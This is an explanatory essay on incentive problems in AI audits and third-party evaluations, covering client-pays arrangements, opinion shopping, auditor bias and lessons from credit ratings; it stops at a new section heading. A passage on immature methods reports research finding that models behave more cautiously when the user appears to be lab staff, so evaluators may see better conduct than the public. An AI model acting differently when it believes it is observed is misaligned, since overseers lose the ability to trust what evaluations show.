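# Incentive Problems in AI Audits and Third-Party Evaluations

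## What is an AI audit, and who pays for it?

In an AI audit, an outside body checks an AI developer's claims, practices or legal compliance against stated criteria and gives an opinion on them. Audits are one kind of outside check, along with model testing and certification. All of these serve customers, investors, regulators and others who must act on a verdict they cannot verify. The developer usually chooses the outside body, pays it or controls what it may see. Accountants, credit rating agencies and factory inspectors have worked under similar arrangements for decades, with some well-known failures.

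In one early case, HireVue, which sells tools for interviewing and screening job applicants, commissioned the consulting firm ORCAA to audit its product. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that HireVue controlled the scope of the audit. ORCAA reviewed the documentation of only one of the company's candidate assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue handled all public communication of the results through its own public relations channels and required anyone who wanted to see them to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

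A reader of those results can conclude only that an outside firm reviewed the paperwork for one assessment, and that whatever it found did not stop HireVue from publicising the outcome. The results don't cover HireVue's other assessments, and ORCAA did not test the models, so the results don't show how they score real applicants. Because HireVue ran the publicity, a reader also cannot know whether or how the public would have learned of a serious fault. ORCAA may have worked honestly within a scope too small to answer the question its readers care about.

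The largest developers have since faced disputes over scope too. In November 2026 OpenAI brought in Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Six Apollo evaluators were to spend four months inside the company. By early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). OpenAI called that a mischaracterisation.

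### What each kind of check examines

People use the word "audit" loosely. In early 2025 Holistic AI, a London security and compliance firm, tried to trick Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet into breaking its safety rules. The model earned a perfect score, and Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025) presented the exercise as an independent audit. It was more strictly a model evaluation, in which an evaluator tests a model to learn what it can do or how well its protections hold, and reports the results.

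Evaluations differ in how much they rely on the developer's own work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders review how the developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions hold up. In a robustness assessment, they examine the same safety claims with different methods. Confirmatory assessments can catch sloppy reasoning, but they are largely limited to the questions the developer chose to ask.

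Raji and colleagues describe an audit as a comparison between how a product actually behaves and clearly stated expectations, standards and claims. An audit can also cover a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote with more than 30 others, recommends that auditors look beyond individual systems to a developer's information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The auditor produces an opinion. BABL AI, a firm that sells audits, explains in its blog post *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that testing yields evidence, and that assurance is the separate step in which an independent practitioner judges that evidence and issues an opinion others can rely on.

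In certification, a certifier checks something against a published standard and issues a pass, a grade or a certificate. Certifiers often check a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and records through which a company runs an activity. A management system certificate covers those procedures but doesn't establish how any particular model behaves. Conformity assessment, a term from product law, is the procedure a manufacturer must complete to show that a product meets legal requirements. It ends in a declaration or a certificate. Depending on the product, the manufacturer may do the assessment itself or may have to bring in an outside body.

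Mistaking one of these for another can lead a reader to seriously wrong conclusions. A company's model may pass every test while its staff ignore the security rules, and excellent paperwork doesn't prevent a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Who stands where

Auditors also classify audits by who performs them, and Raji and colleagues apply the same categories to AI. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes in detail how developers could give this job to an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. In a second-party audit, a customer or other contractual partner audits a supplier, or hires someone to do it, typically to check that the supplier has kept to the contract. A government agency buying facial recognition software might demand one.

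Third-party audits are done by ostensibly independent bodies. They range from the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it goes on the market to Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook commissioned in 2018, assessing the human rights effects of Facebook's entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues argue that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the audited company selects the auditor, pays it and decides its scope and access, and if little has to happen after the audit.

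All of these arrangements involve four roles: the developer; the assessor, who may be an evaluator, auditor or certifier; the relying party, who acts on the verdict without being able to check it; and the overseer of the assessors. An example from business software is SOC 2, a report on a company's security controls that corporate customers routinely demand. In the chain that The State of AI describes, the American accountants' institute writes the criteria, a licensed accounting firm does the examination, peer reviewers check the accounting firm, and the buyer gets a report listing the scope, the procedures and any exceptions. The company under examination hires the accounting firm and pays its fee, so The State of AI goes too far in saying that the firm has no stake in the result. Peer review exists partly because of this payment arrangement.

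In 2022, Raji and colleagues proposed an oversight board for AI auditors, citing the American body that supervises the auditors of public companies. AI auditing had no such body then and still has none. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts credible oversight of auditors first among the conditions for its scheme. In September 2026, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body together. If developers founded and funded the overseer, the concern about who pays auditors would apply to the overseer too.

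### The market in 2026

Funding for AI audits and attention to them grew quickly in 2026. In January Brundage launched AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits and works on standards for them but does not conduct any. Kahn reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) that it had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and within a week Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). By December six companies had told the White House that they would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan points out in *White House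 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

The Accenture deal is a clear example of the client-pays model, in which the assessed company selects and pays its assessor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better but will fund the work directly because neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which gives it a reason to want the product to be safe. But Accenture also earns fees by helping other businesses deploy AI, so an alarming finding about Claude could hurt its sales.

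Non-profit evaluators depend less on developers' money. METR, which evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), announced in an August 2026 funding update that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its risk assessments. However much funding METR raises, it still depends on Anthropic for that access.

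| Kind of assessor | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluators, such as METR | The developer | Outside funders, at least in part | The developer; the public, subject to redactions |
| Commercial testing firms, such as Accenture's AI business, Faculty | The developer | The developer | The developer, which may hold a right to approve publication |
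| Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | The government sets the task; developers often take part voluntarily | Taxpayers | The government and the developer; the public sees what the institute publishes |
| Accounting and certification firms | The company under assessment | The company under assessment | The company, which shows the report or certificate to customers |

The last column is disputed. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because they were concerned about trade secrets. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial freedom only weeks earlier. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports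 from new firms. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports and usually removes only secret details. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes both replies. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) recorded that OpenAI had the final say over which parts of an outside report went into its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

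In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues compared audit schemes across American finance, health, transport, environmental protection and other fields. In every scheme where the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor, the auditor also needed accreditation from an official body. They examined only a selection of schemes, so the pattern may not hold everywhere. Frontier AI companies also choose and pay their auditors, but those auditors don't need accreditation. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Four years ago, when most proposals for AI audits still assumed that companies would run the audits themselves, the paper warned that rushing into auditing while ignoring how other industries had designed their audits would repeat those industries' failures.

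### Why assurance is hard to buy well

Economists use the term "credence good" for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Assurance is close to a pure example. A clean report that took a skilled team four months may look much like one that took a week of reading documents. A flaw that a weak report missed may cause harm only years later, and if nobody ever triggers it, the careless assessor keeps as good a record as the careful one. Reputation therefore works more slowly as a check on assessors than on most sellers.

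The party that pays for an audit is also rarely the one that needs the findings. A developer buying an assessment may want to find its own faults, but it also wants a result it can show to customers, soon and at a reasonable price. Kahn reports that Brundage expects insurers, investors and large corporate customers to start demanding audits. That would help most if they commissioned the audits themselves, since an insurer that has to pay for a failure has a strong reason to want a strict auditor. If they only ask to see a report, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

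For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested vendors' facial recognition systems without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside project called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem, the agency's results, made public in 2019, showed that people of Asian or African American descent could be 100 times as likely to be misidentified as white men. Raji and colleagues count this among the failures caused by limited audit capacity.

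### Three causes of a wrong clean report

The facial recognition case also matters because it happened at a public agency, outside the client-pays model. A clean report can be wrong even when nobody had a financial motive to slant it, and it helps to distinguish three causes of such errors.

An incentive failure occurs when an assessor could have found or reported a fault but had reasons not to, such as fees, the hope of further work, or friendship. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that he worries embedded evaluators, who have a desk and a badge at the developer, will come to see its staff as friends. This is a prediction, since embedded evaluation is too new to have a track record.

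An audit fails through incompetence when a better team would have caught the fault. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs to match the development team role for role, because otherwise some of the work goes unexamined. Few people have both the technical and governance knowledge needed, and the companies that would face audits often hire them away with lucrative offers. The shortage worsens the incentive problem because an auditor may be examining a future employer.

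Immature methods are a separate problem, because even the best team with no ties to the developer would miss the fault. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator whom a model takes for lab staff may therefore see somewhat better behaviour than the public gets. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not know how to solve this.

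An outsider can seldom tell from a single wrong report what caused the error. Researchers can isolate the effect of incentives by keeping the work the same and changing who pays. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial that did this for environmental audits, where auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. A common fund would not stop a model from behaving better when it is being tested. But poor methods make bad incentives harder to detect. Where the profession has not agreed on what an adequate test includes, an assessor who wants to keep a client can choose a less demanding test and defend the choice as professional judgement.

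## Why would an auditor go easy on a client?

An auditor that finds a serious fault in a developer's model can report it and risk losing the client, or issue a clean report and hope nobody finds out. An auditor that cared only about money would choose whichever option costs less on average.

### When honesty pays

Let V be the future profit the auditor expects from keeping the client, and q the added chance of losing that client after an adverse report. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a false clean report, and L the auditor's loss if that happens, from lawsuits, fines and the departure of other clients. Honesty costs the auditor qV on average and leniency costs it pL, so honesty pays only when:

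pL ≥ qV

In a hypothetical example, a client is worth $6 million in future profit to its auditor. An honest, adverse report would raise the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, for an expected cost of 0.5 × $6 million = $3 million. Leniency would carry a 2% chance of exposure, which would cost the auditor $50 million, for an expected cost of 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million. The auditor can therefore expect to be $2 million better off by being lenient. A large enough change in any one of the four numbers would remove this advantage, and different safeguards change different numbers.

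| Variable | In the example | Value that restores balance | Kind of safeguard that moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of exposure | 2% | 6% | Back-checks, in which a second party repeats part of the audit; incident reporting |
| L, loss if exposed | $50 million | $150 million | Legal liability, fines, loss of the right to audit |
| q, added chance of losing the client | 1/2 | 1/6 | Fixed terms, or appointment by someone other than the client |
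| V, future profit from the client | $6 million | $2 million | Limits on selling the client other services, or on how long an auditor may keep it |

Smaller changes also add up. If p is 3%, L is $75 million and q is 37.5%, both sides of the condition equal $2.25 million.

The condition leaves out professional ethics. Some auditors would never sign a report they knew to be false, so they don't make this comparison. For others, dishonesty brings personal harm, such as guilt or the contempt of colleagues. If E is the amount of money that would just make up for that harm, the condition becomes pL + E ≥ qV. In the example, E would have to be at least $2 million for the condition to hold.

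An audit firm and the person who runs the audit may also have different financial incentives. A scandal can cost the firm far more than one client will ever pay it, but a partner whose income depends on sales may still want to keep that client happy. Max Bazerman and colleagues describe a possible example in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997). Phar-Mor, an American discount drugstore chain, overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years, and a jury found its former auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, liable to a group of investors. The investors contended that the partner in charge was eager for business because the firm had denied him extra profit-sharing for selling too few of its services.

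### Why large auditors should be more independent

In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor gains from keeping a client (V) and why it might lose more if it were caught cheating (L). Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her argument step by step in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. DeAngelo assumed that an auditor learns a client's business in the first year, so later audits cost it less. Auditors competing for a new client therefore bid below cost at first, which is known as low-balling, and recover the money through later fees that exceed their costs. An auditor loses this later surplus if the client leaves unexpectedly, so the client has some power over the auditor. But the auditor earns similar surpluses from its other clients, and could lose those too if they learned that it had cheated. DeAngelo compared the surpluses from other clients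 to a bond that the auditor posts as a guarantee of good behaviour. The more clients an auditor has, the larger the bond, so larger auditors should be more independent.

The honesty condition gives a rough idea of how many clients this takes. Suppose that an auditor has n clients, each worth V, and that exposure would drive away all the others. L is then (n − 1)V, and V cancels out of the condition, leaving n ≥ 1 + q/p. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.02, the auditor needs at least 26 clients. Frontier AI has nowhere near that many developers. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire an auditor. Even if one auditor signed up all six, cheating for one client would put only the other five at risk, and the chance of exposure would have to be at least 10% to keep the auditor honest.

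Simunic and Stein criticized DeAngelo's theory because nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. One seems plausible in AI, though, where an evaluator has to learn a developer's private tools and training methods. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach and report it. The fear of losing other clients gives an auditor a reason to report what it has found, but Simunic and Stein thought the connection between that fear and the chance of finding anything was vague. In AI auditing, where test methods are immature, discovering a breach may well be harder than reporting it.

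The argument also applies to non-profit evaluators that charge developers nothing, with V as the value of continued access.

### How honest auditors can produce a false clean report

A developer can get a false clean report even if every auditor it hires is honest, by commissioning several assessments and publishing only the most favorable one. This practice is called opinion shopping.

Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each assessor independently misses it with probability 0.2. If the developer commissions one assessment, it has a 20% chance of getting a clean report. If it commissions three in private, the chance of getting at least one clean report rises to 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. If the developer had to publish all three reports, readers would be well protected, because all three assessors would miss the flaw only 0.8% of the time.

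How badly this misleads readers depends on what they know. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a flaw, and assessors never raise false alarms. A clean report from the only assessment should lower the reader's estimate to about 17%. If the report is the best of three, the estimate should be about 33%, but a reader who doesn't know about the other two will still settle on 17%.

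The calculation depends on the assessors making independent mistakes. If all three run the same tests, they'll tend to miss the same flaws. The developer then gains less by shopping around, but readers also learn less from seeing all three reports.

Skreta and Veldkamp studied this problem in a 2009 model of credit ratings, which assumes that rating agencies truthfully pass on what they learn and that some investors are naive. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) summarises the result: the noisier the agencies' information, the more room companies have to shop for a good rating at the expense of those investors. The same happens in the three-assessor example. If each assessor misses the flaw only 5% of the time, shopping raises the chance of a false clean report from 5% to about 14%. With a miss rate of 40%, it raises the chance from 40% to about 78%. Shopping is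 therefore a greater risk in a field with unreliable tests, even if all its assessors are honest.

Developers can also choose the order in which they approach assessors. Bolton and colleagues describe a model by Farhi, Lerner and Tirole in which a seller may apply to a strict certifier first and, if rejected, turn to an easier one. This works if the rejection stays secret and buyers can't infer it.

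Readers could protect themselves by treating a missing report as a bad one, but only if they know it is missing. Cole and Cooley reach a similar conclusion about credit ratings in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*. In their model, having issuers pay for ratings is efficient if someone can force disclosure. Otherwise, investors learn less from the ratings they see.

### Why more competition may not help

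Bolton and colleagues drop the assumption that raters are honest. In their model, a company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A rating agency gets an imperfect private signal of the investment's quality and shows the company a proposed rating. The company pays only if it chooses to publish the rating. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, while sophisticated investors allow for the agency's incentives. If the agency gives a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment then defaults, investors find out and ignore that agency from then on.

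The agency inflates its rating whenever the fee exceeds its expected loss from a damaged reputation. This is the honesty condition with q equal to 1 and V equal to the fee, since a company never pays to publish a bad rating. Trusting investors raise the fee that an inflated rating can earn. In the model, agencies therefore inflate ratings more in boom times, when more investors are trusting and an agency is less likely to be found out. They are also more lenient with their more important clients.

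A second agency may give investors another rating to learn from, but it also gives the company another chance to shop for a favorable one. Bolton and colleagues found that the market as a whole does worse with two agencies than with one under a broad range of conditions. When they extended the model to two periods, so that an agency's reputation depended on its future profits, the market did better with one agency in every case. The damage comes from shopping. A lone agency can earn more from an inflated rating than either of two competitors can, although it probably also has more future business to lose. Using a separate model in *Credit Rating and Competition* (2010), Camanho, Deb and Liu found that competition also makes the agencies themselves more inclined to inflate ratings.

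These models give good reason to doubt that more auditors will mean stricter audits as long as developers can choose among them and hide the results. They make a weak case for having a single AI auditor, however. Bolton and colleagues take the reputation cost in their main model as given, and they acknowledge that customers who catch a lone agency lying have nowhere else to go. An auditor without competitors might therefore survive a scandal that would ruin it in a crowded market.

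The same pressure may affect the bodies that qualify auditors. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, noted that two associations had launched certificate programmes for people working in AI governance and auditing, and expected more to follow. They warned that competing programmes could lower their standards to train people faster and more cheaply, but offered no data showing that standards had fallen.

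### Is reputation enough?

Critics accused rating agencies of being deliberately lax before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies replied that cheating would have been too dangerous because their reputation was at stake. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines this defence in a model with a single agency whose reputation depends on its record. In the model, reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency will be too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

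Bolton and colleagues point out that the model can produce cycles in which an agency builds a reputation through accurate ratings and then exploits it by selling inflated ones. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an auditor's latest report is honest. If the result carries over to AI, a firm that only assesses frontier models poses more risk than an accounting firm with a small AI practice, which has more income elsewhere to protect. That income deters inflated reports only if the accounting firm's other clients would leave over a bad AI audit.

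A false report also has to be discovered before it can damage the auditor's reputation. The fault must cause visible harm, and investigators must trace the harm to the fault and establish that the auditor knew about it. If the chances of these three steps are 20%, 50% and 20%, the chance of discovery, p, is 2%, as in the worked example. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". It would be even more extreme for AI, where outsiders can seldom tell a dishonest report from an honest mistake.

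Concern for reputation is especially unlikely to keep an auditor honest when the potential harm is rare and severe. If the chance of exposure falls to 1 in 1,000 and honesty still costs $3 million, the auditor's loss if exposed, L, has to reach $3 billion for honesty to break even. Greater severity doesn't make up for rarity, because an auditor can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the public $10 billion and certainly expose the auditor. The expected cost is $10 million for the public but $50,000 for an auditor with $50 million at stake.

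*Does Size Still Matter?* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses the term "deep pocket theory" for the idea that financially stronger audit firms deliver better audits. A new AI auditor with $10 million in assets can't pay a $150 million judgment. If it can lose only $10 million, p in the worked example has to reach 30% before honesty is more profitable. Delay weakens the threat further, because an auditor that discounts future money at 7% a year treats a $50 million loss ten years from now as about $25 million today.

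Concern for reputation should discourage lenient audits much more when the public can easily find the faults an auditor missed. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot resists attempts to get around its safety rules, users can start testing that claim on the day of release. Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, model a similar check on credit rating agencies. After an agency issues a rating, traders buy and sell the credit risk, and the price gives the public another measure of that risk. In the model, more informative trading makes rating errors easier to see, so the agency becomes more careful. The public has no check on an AI auditor as direct as a market price when a dangerous ability appears only in unusual circumstances or when a developer uses a model only internally.

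Some economists think the focus on who pays is misplaced. The working paper *Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings, including rules that tie banks' capital to risk, probably distorted ratings more than the issuer-pays arrangement did. One possible reason is that a company legally required to have a clean report needs one even if it comes from an auditor nobody respects any more, so an auditor that loses its reputation loses less business. Compulsory AI audits would carry the same risk unless the authorities could bar bad auditors from the market.

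### Bias without calculation

An auditor can also favour a client without intending to. "The Impossibility of Auditor Independence" (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) argues that bias usually enters unconsciously, while auditors are forming their judgements, and that deliberate misreporting is much less common. Auditors who believe their own reports see no reason to fear exposure, so a higher probability of exposure (p) or a larger loss from it (L) gives them little reason to change.

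Bazerman and colleagues based this argument largely on experiments by Loewenstein and others. Participants took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle, read the case file, and predicted how much a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did. Paying participants for accurate predictions did not noticeably reduce this bias, and neither did having them write essays arguing the other side's case. Participants who were told about the bias expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. The bias was much smaller when participants learned their side only after reading the file, which suggests that taking a side had changed how they interpreted the evidence.

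Several features of auditing make such a bias more likely, according to the article. The auditor knows the client's staff personally, while the people a false report would hurt are anonymous. Losing a client hurts immediately, while a bad report may not cause trouble for years. Problems often grow slowly enough for the auditor to get used to them, and vague standards make it easy to justify a favourable interpretation. These features could also apply to an evaluator who works inside an AI company for months and has to decide, without agreed thresholds, whether a test result is worrying.

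Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. This gap appeared even though no money changed hands and the form that participants signed beforehand had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, which probably made them more careful to avoid bias. Both groups rejected most of the accounts, so the experiment supports some bias in doubtful cases but does not come close to showing that objectivity is psychologically impossible, as the 1997 article claimed.

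In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues had members of the public act as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company. Each agent gave a public valuation and then a private one, and earned a bonus if the private one was close to a panel of experts' valuation. The experts had valued the company at $14 million. Sellers' agents privately valued it at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figures by about $0.1 million.

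Some of these agents received a fixed fee, some received more if their side got a better price, and some could hope for future business from their client. These differences in pay had no significant effect on their private valuations. If that holds for auditors, removing the financial stake would leave some of the bias in place as long as the auditor still felt answerable to the client. But the experiment had only 56 agents across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The agents also openly represented one side, which auditors are not supposed to do.

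A third experiment varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. The agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few minutes of small talk is very different from months of working in a developer's office, so the result is only weak evidence on whether Chiodo is right to worry about embedded evaluators.

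## What happened with credit ratings and company accounts?

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from triple-A down to D, for default. Agencies once sold these opinions to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites one explanation from earlier work, which is that cheap photocopying let investors copy ratings and pass them on, so agencies had trouble getting readers to pay. Published AI audits face the same difficulty, since nobody has much reason to buy a report they can read for free.

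### What changed when issuers started paying

For four years, Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings while S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. During those four years, Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. That rise was enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

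Both agencies rated the same bonds, so a general change in the economy or in bond quality can't easily explain the result. S&P's ratings also rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating. This helps to rule out better information as the explanation. Becker and Milbourn note that agencies consider a company's private information only if the company pays them, so S&P may have learned more about its clients after 1974, but that should have affected ratings of other bonds too.

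The comparison can't show which agency was right. S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, but they may have been too harsh before the switch. The study shows that who paid had a modest effect on ratings at one agency, but not how many bad bonds got good ratings as a result.

### The triple-A mortgage securities

The best-known failure of issuer-paid ratings came three decades later. Before 2008, banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them and sold claims on the pool in slices. The lowest slices absorbed the first losses. In a $100 million pool, a top slice of $80 million would lose nothing unless the pool's losses exceeded $20 million. If a rating agency expected losses of 5%, that slice looked extremely safe. If losses reached 25%, its owners lost $5 million.

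Rating agencies typically gave triple-A ratings to 80% to 95% of a deal backed by riskier mortgages. Banks also pooled the lower-rated slices of many deals and divided those pools into new slices, some of which the agencies rated triple-A. Most of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006, so they tended to default together.

The bank that put a mortgage deal together chose and paid the rating agencies, and it controlled what they could see. An agency can rate an ordinary company from its published accounts even if the company refuses to pay, and Becker and Milbourn report that Moody's and S&P did this for essentially all public corporate bonds in the United States. Mortgage deals had no such public record, so a bank could prevent a rating by withholding the information. Outside evaluators of AI models are in a similar position when they need a developer's unreleased models or internal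 records.

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crisis, and its chair, Phil Angelides, called Moody's "a Triple-A factory". He said Moody's had given the rating to 42,625 residential mortgage securities, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010). The Commission noted in its conclusions that only six private-sector American companies held a triple-A rating during its inquiry. Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded.

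The causes the Commission listed for the breakdown at Moody's included pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, flawed computer models, a drive for market share, too few resources and a lack of public oversight. Nobody rated the same deals under a different payment arrangement, so nobody can say how much of that 83% was due to issuer-pays rather than the other causes. But slices that only one agency had rated were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if banks had been shopping for ratings.

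A security can be downgraded without causing its investors a loss. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2016), a preliminary draft, examined what mortgage securities without government backing had paid out by the end of 2013 and concluded that the triple-A ones "did ok". That did not help investors who had to sell in 2008, or banks whose required capital depended on the rating.

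Public supervisors did badly too. The Commission found that regulators kept rating banks as safe and sound even while their troubles mounted, and often downgraded them only just before they collapsed. Opinion shopping can happen with public assessors as well as private ones. The government had let financial firms pick their preferred regulators, in what the Commission called "a race to the weakest supervisor".

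### Two kinds of competitor

Many politicians and investors thought that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this with data from 1995 to 2006, using the growth of Fitch, a third agency paid by bond issuers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could check whether ratings from Moody's and S&P changed more where Fitch had grown more.

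The researchers found that ratings became more generous as Fitch grew. When its market share rose by 14 percentage points, the average company's rating rose by 0.19 of a step (one step is, for instance, from A− to A), as if about one company in five had moved up a step. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect shrank to the equivalent of about one company in nine moving up a step, and was only weakly significant. For individual bonds, the effect was equivalent to about one in 17 moving up a step.

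Ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the difference between bonds' market yields, and they were worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, where Fitch's share was low, companies with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with the safer, investment-grade ratings. Where its share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

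The main obstacle to blaming competition is that Fitch didn't enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth in an industry and rising demand for debt or higher profits there. Accounting figures predicted default at least as well where Fitch had a large share, so Fitch had not simply moved into industries that were hard to assess. To exclude the influence of later events, Becker and Milbourn also replaced Fitch's actual share with one predicted from its 1995 share. These checks make it more plausible that competition affected the ratings, but other changes within particular industries could still have affected both Fitch's share and the ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) later re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share, and the question is not settled.

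If competition did the damage, Becker and Milbourn think it was probably because Fitch reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring, and so the reason to protect it. Shopping is a less likely explanation, since Moody's and S&P rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated, and an issuer couldn't hide a bad rating that either agency gave. Becker and Milbourn's study leaves out mortgage securities, where issuers had more freedom to shop. It also cites work on stock analysts that found competition helped. Those analysts get their income indirectly from the investors who use their advice, and their short-term forecasts are soon proved right or wrong.

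Competition from Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that sells its ratings to investors, seems to have had the opposite effect. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, compared S&P's ratings of companies before and after Egan-Jones began covering them. The sample had about 12,000 observations on 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to CFA Institute's summary of the paper, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating* (2014). After Egan-Jones arrived, S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk. Share prices or other market measures of a company's value also reacted more strongly in the three days around an S&P downgrade, which suggests that investors were learning more from it.

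S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones had given the lower rating, so it was not just copying its rival. A lower public rating from a rival makes leniency easier to spot, and S&P may have wanted to avoid embarrassment. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, perhaps because their risks were already changing. Several scandals during the study period also put pressure on S&P. Xia's comparison is good evidence that an independent rival can help, though it is less conclusive than a trial that randomly assigns which companies the rival covers.

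Investor-paid ratings are not necessarily better. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared corporate bond ratings from Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with those from S&P and Fitch, which are paid by issuers. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict, with similar or lower accuracy. Changing who pays may be less useful than adding a second rating from an agency with a different payer.

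### The plan to assign raters

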